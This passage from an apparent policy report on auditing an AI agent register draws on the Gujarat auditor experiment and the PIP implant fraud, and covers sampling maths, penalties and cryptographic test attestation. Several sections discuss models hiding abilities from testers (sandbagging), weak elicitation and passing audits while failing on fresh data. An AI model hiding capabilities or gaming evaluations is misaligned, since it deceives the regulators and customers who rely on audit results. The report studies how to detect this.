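The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But it began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so there was no randomised comparison. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who back-check them.

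The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of the fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers think those readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

Two laboratories that look for an agent's hidden ability with the same weak prompts will agree, and both may be wrong. Back-checks of chimneys don't have this weakness, because laboratories that measure the same smoke competently should get similar results, and both will be roughly right. Back-checks of agents would show whether the first laboratory did the test and reported it honestly, but not whether the test was any good. Paying laboratories for agreement could even discourage them from trying harder. For dangerous abilities, it would be better to pay a bonus to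 whichever laboratory gets the agent to do the most.

The experiment's lessons about who chooses and pays the auditor transfer most easily to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) applied the Gujarat result to AI and concluded that the audited company should ideally neither choose nor pay its auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more cautious. They recommend standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and so have an interest in more auditing, but these proposals would restrict their own organisations.

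A register could copy the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. If a laboratory test costs 5,000 euros, a register of 10,000 agents could test 200 of them each year and have a second laboratory repeat 40 of those tests for 1.2 million euros. That is 120 euros per listed agent, which the register could collect as a fee. The register should also publish how it chose each laboratory, what access the laboratory had and whether the laboratory had enough time. The checklist for test reports in *Audit Cards* (2025) includes all three.

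### A certified implant with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that an outside body had certified. From October 2002 it filled many of them with a gel that the certifier had not approved. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants.

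The fraud was not hard to find. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), accepted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. PIP had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it had not faked any purchases of the approved one. The certifier's auditors had checked the purchasing department without noticing the gap. One question to the approved supplier would have exposed the fraud, as would a surprise visit, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming.

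The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, replied in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP had deceived it with extensive false documents, and that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants. The criminal courts had treated it as a victim of the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2017 that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, but must act on signs that a product may break the rules. The French court decided that the missing purchases were such a sign. It upheld the finding that the certifier had been negligent, but sent the question of damages back to a lower court. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further French rulings in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections.

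An auditor could ask Fenwick's suppliers the same sort of question. If Larkbook's entry names one commercial model but Fenwick has bought no access to it this year, the entry is wrong. The supplier of a code tool could say whether Fenwick has an account. Asking costs almost nothing, and the answers do not depend on what the agent does in a test.

### How many agents to check

Suppose a register lists 10,000 agents and 5% of the declarations are false, which makes 500. If the operators check a random sample of n agents with a test that catches every falsehood, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

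1 − 0.95^n.

With a sample of 59 agents, the chance is 95%. The size of the register hardly matters, so a register of 100,000 agents would also need a sample of about 59.

The operators need a larger sample to show that false declarations are rare than to show that they exist. If they check 300 agents at random and find no false declarations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all declarations are false, because a rate of 1% or more would have produced at least one failure in about 95 of 100 such samples. Even then, up to 100 of the 10,000 declarations could be false, and the operators would not know which ones.

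### When lying stops paying

A developer that thinks only about money will lie if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Lying stops paying when

inspection rate × detection rate × penalty > gain.

Suppose a false declaration is worth 50,000 euros to Fenwick, the register inspects 2% of its entries, and the test catches 70% of false ones. Fenwick's chance of being caught is 1.4%, so the penalty must exceed about 3.6 million euros to deter a false declaration. If Fenwick's turnover is 2 million euros, it couldn't pay that much, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm adds no deterrence.

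More inspections would therefore help more than a larger fine.

| Share of entries inspected | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | €3.6 million |
| 20%, the back-check rate in Gujarat | €357,000 |
| 100% | €71,000 |

The EU AI Act would cap the fine for a firm of this size at 60,000 euros, which is too low to deter lying even if inspectors checked everyone. But removal from the register could cost Fenwick far more if most of its clients find Larkbook there. This applies only to deliberate lies.

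Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of true declarations. If the operators tested all 10,000 agents, they would catch 350 of the 500 false declarations but also flag 475 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 350 of the 825 flags, or 42%, would be correct. A flag should therefore lead to a second test, not a fine. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 91% of the agents that failed both would have false declarations, though the operators would then catch only 245 of the 500. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because whatever causes an error in one test may also cause one in the next.

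### When the test misses most falsehoods

A detection rate of 70% may be realistic for a claim about bookkeeping accuracy. The auditing game for sandbagging suggests that the rate could be close to zero for an ability that a model hides. The table changes only the detection rate. Its third column assumes that a closer look clears every honest developer.

| False declarations the test catches | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Highest plausible false rate after 300 clean checks | Penalty needed if the register inspects 2% | Flags that are right |
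|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 1% | €2.5 million | 51% |
| 70% | 85 | 1.4% | €3.6 million | 42% |
| 10% | About 600 | 10% | €25 million | 10% |
| 1% | About 6,000 | 99% | €250 million | 1% |
| 0% | No sample is enough | 100% | No penalty is enough | None |

With a detection rate of 1%, finding no hidden abilities in 300 random checks would be compatible with almost every declaration being false. The operators could truthfully report this result, but it would be nearly worthless as evidence that the declarations were accurate.

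The operators therefore need to know the detection rate, which they could measure by planting agents with known hidden abilities among those they send to laboratories. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes what an inspector is supposed to report on. If laboratories found 14 of 20 planted abilities, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 88%. Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than ones that a model has learned to hide, so the true rate could differ.

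### Random checks, updates and staff

Targeted checks can't show how common false declarations are, so a register with money for 500 checks could pick 300 agents at random and the other 200 based on complaints, odd wording or earlier failures. If 15 of the 300 random agents had made false declarations, the rate for the whole register would be roughly 3% to 8%. The random checks would also test the targeting, because if most of the false declarations they found came from agents that had raised no suspicion, the operators would know that they were looking for the wrong signs.

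An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. They propose combining regular deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

If all 10,000 agents changed monthly, there would be 120,000 updates a year, too many for the register to test by hand. It could retest a random 2% of them, or 2,400 a year. A developer that updates its agent 12 times a year would then have about a 22% chance of at least one retest. But the register would need to be told about the updates, and Fenwick might not know that its supplier had changed the underlying model.

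Staff can reveal things that no test would find. Employees at PIP knew about the other gel because they had to hide it, and a Volkswagen employee told regulators what the company had concealed for more than a year. Brundage and colleagues say auditors' access should include staff interviews, which would spare employees from making the first approach. A register could also accept confidential reports and remove developers that punish the people who make them. But in a firm as small as Fenwick, the owner could probably guess who had talked.

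A report from an employee is best used to decide what to test next. It may come from somebody with a grudge. The number of reports depends on how safe employees feel making them, so it can't be used to measure how common false declarations are. Employees also can't report an ability that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Proof that a stated test was run

Cryptography can help with the narrower problem of checking whether a laboratory or developer ran the test it describes on the model it names. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter.

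1. The model's maker and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, so the maker never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the model.
2. The enclave runs the test and calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the exact model, test program and questions.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links these fingerprints to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
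4. When a customer later uses the model through another enclave, the customer gets signed evidence that the answer came from the model with that score.

The last step would stop a developer from passing the test with one model and selling another, if the underlying model's supplier took part.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in a compressed form that scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% uncompressed. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is relative to the same kind of processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the extra cost to about five times. Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware.

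Zero-knowledge proofs don't need secure hardware. They let a developer prove a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that an accepted proof convinces an auditor that a model with fixed but secret weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) produces the stated score on the stated test data. But producing such proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters still takes far too much computing, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

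Ansari (2026) estimates in *Beyond Training* that secure hardware could be ready for this kind of use in two to three years and zero-knowledge proofs in five to ten. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater scored seven of the paper's 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also found that none of the model-testing services offered by Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed their results cryptographically. For now, a register would have to get signed scores from a laboratory.

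Even a valid proof covers only the test that the tester ran. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass a cryptographically valid audit and still do badly on fresh data, so auditors need test data that the developer has not seen. A proof also does not show that the tester tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. Larkbook's hacking score of 12% could carry a valid proof even though stronger elicitation raised it to 46%.
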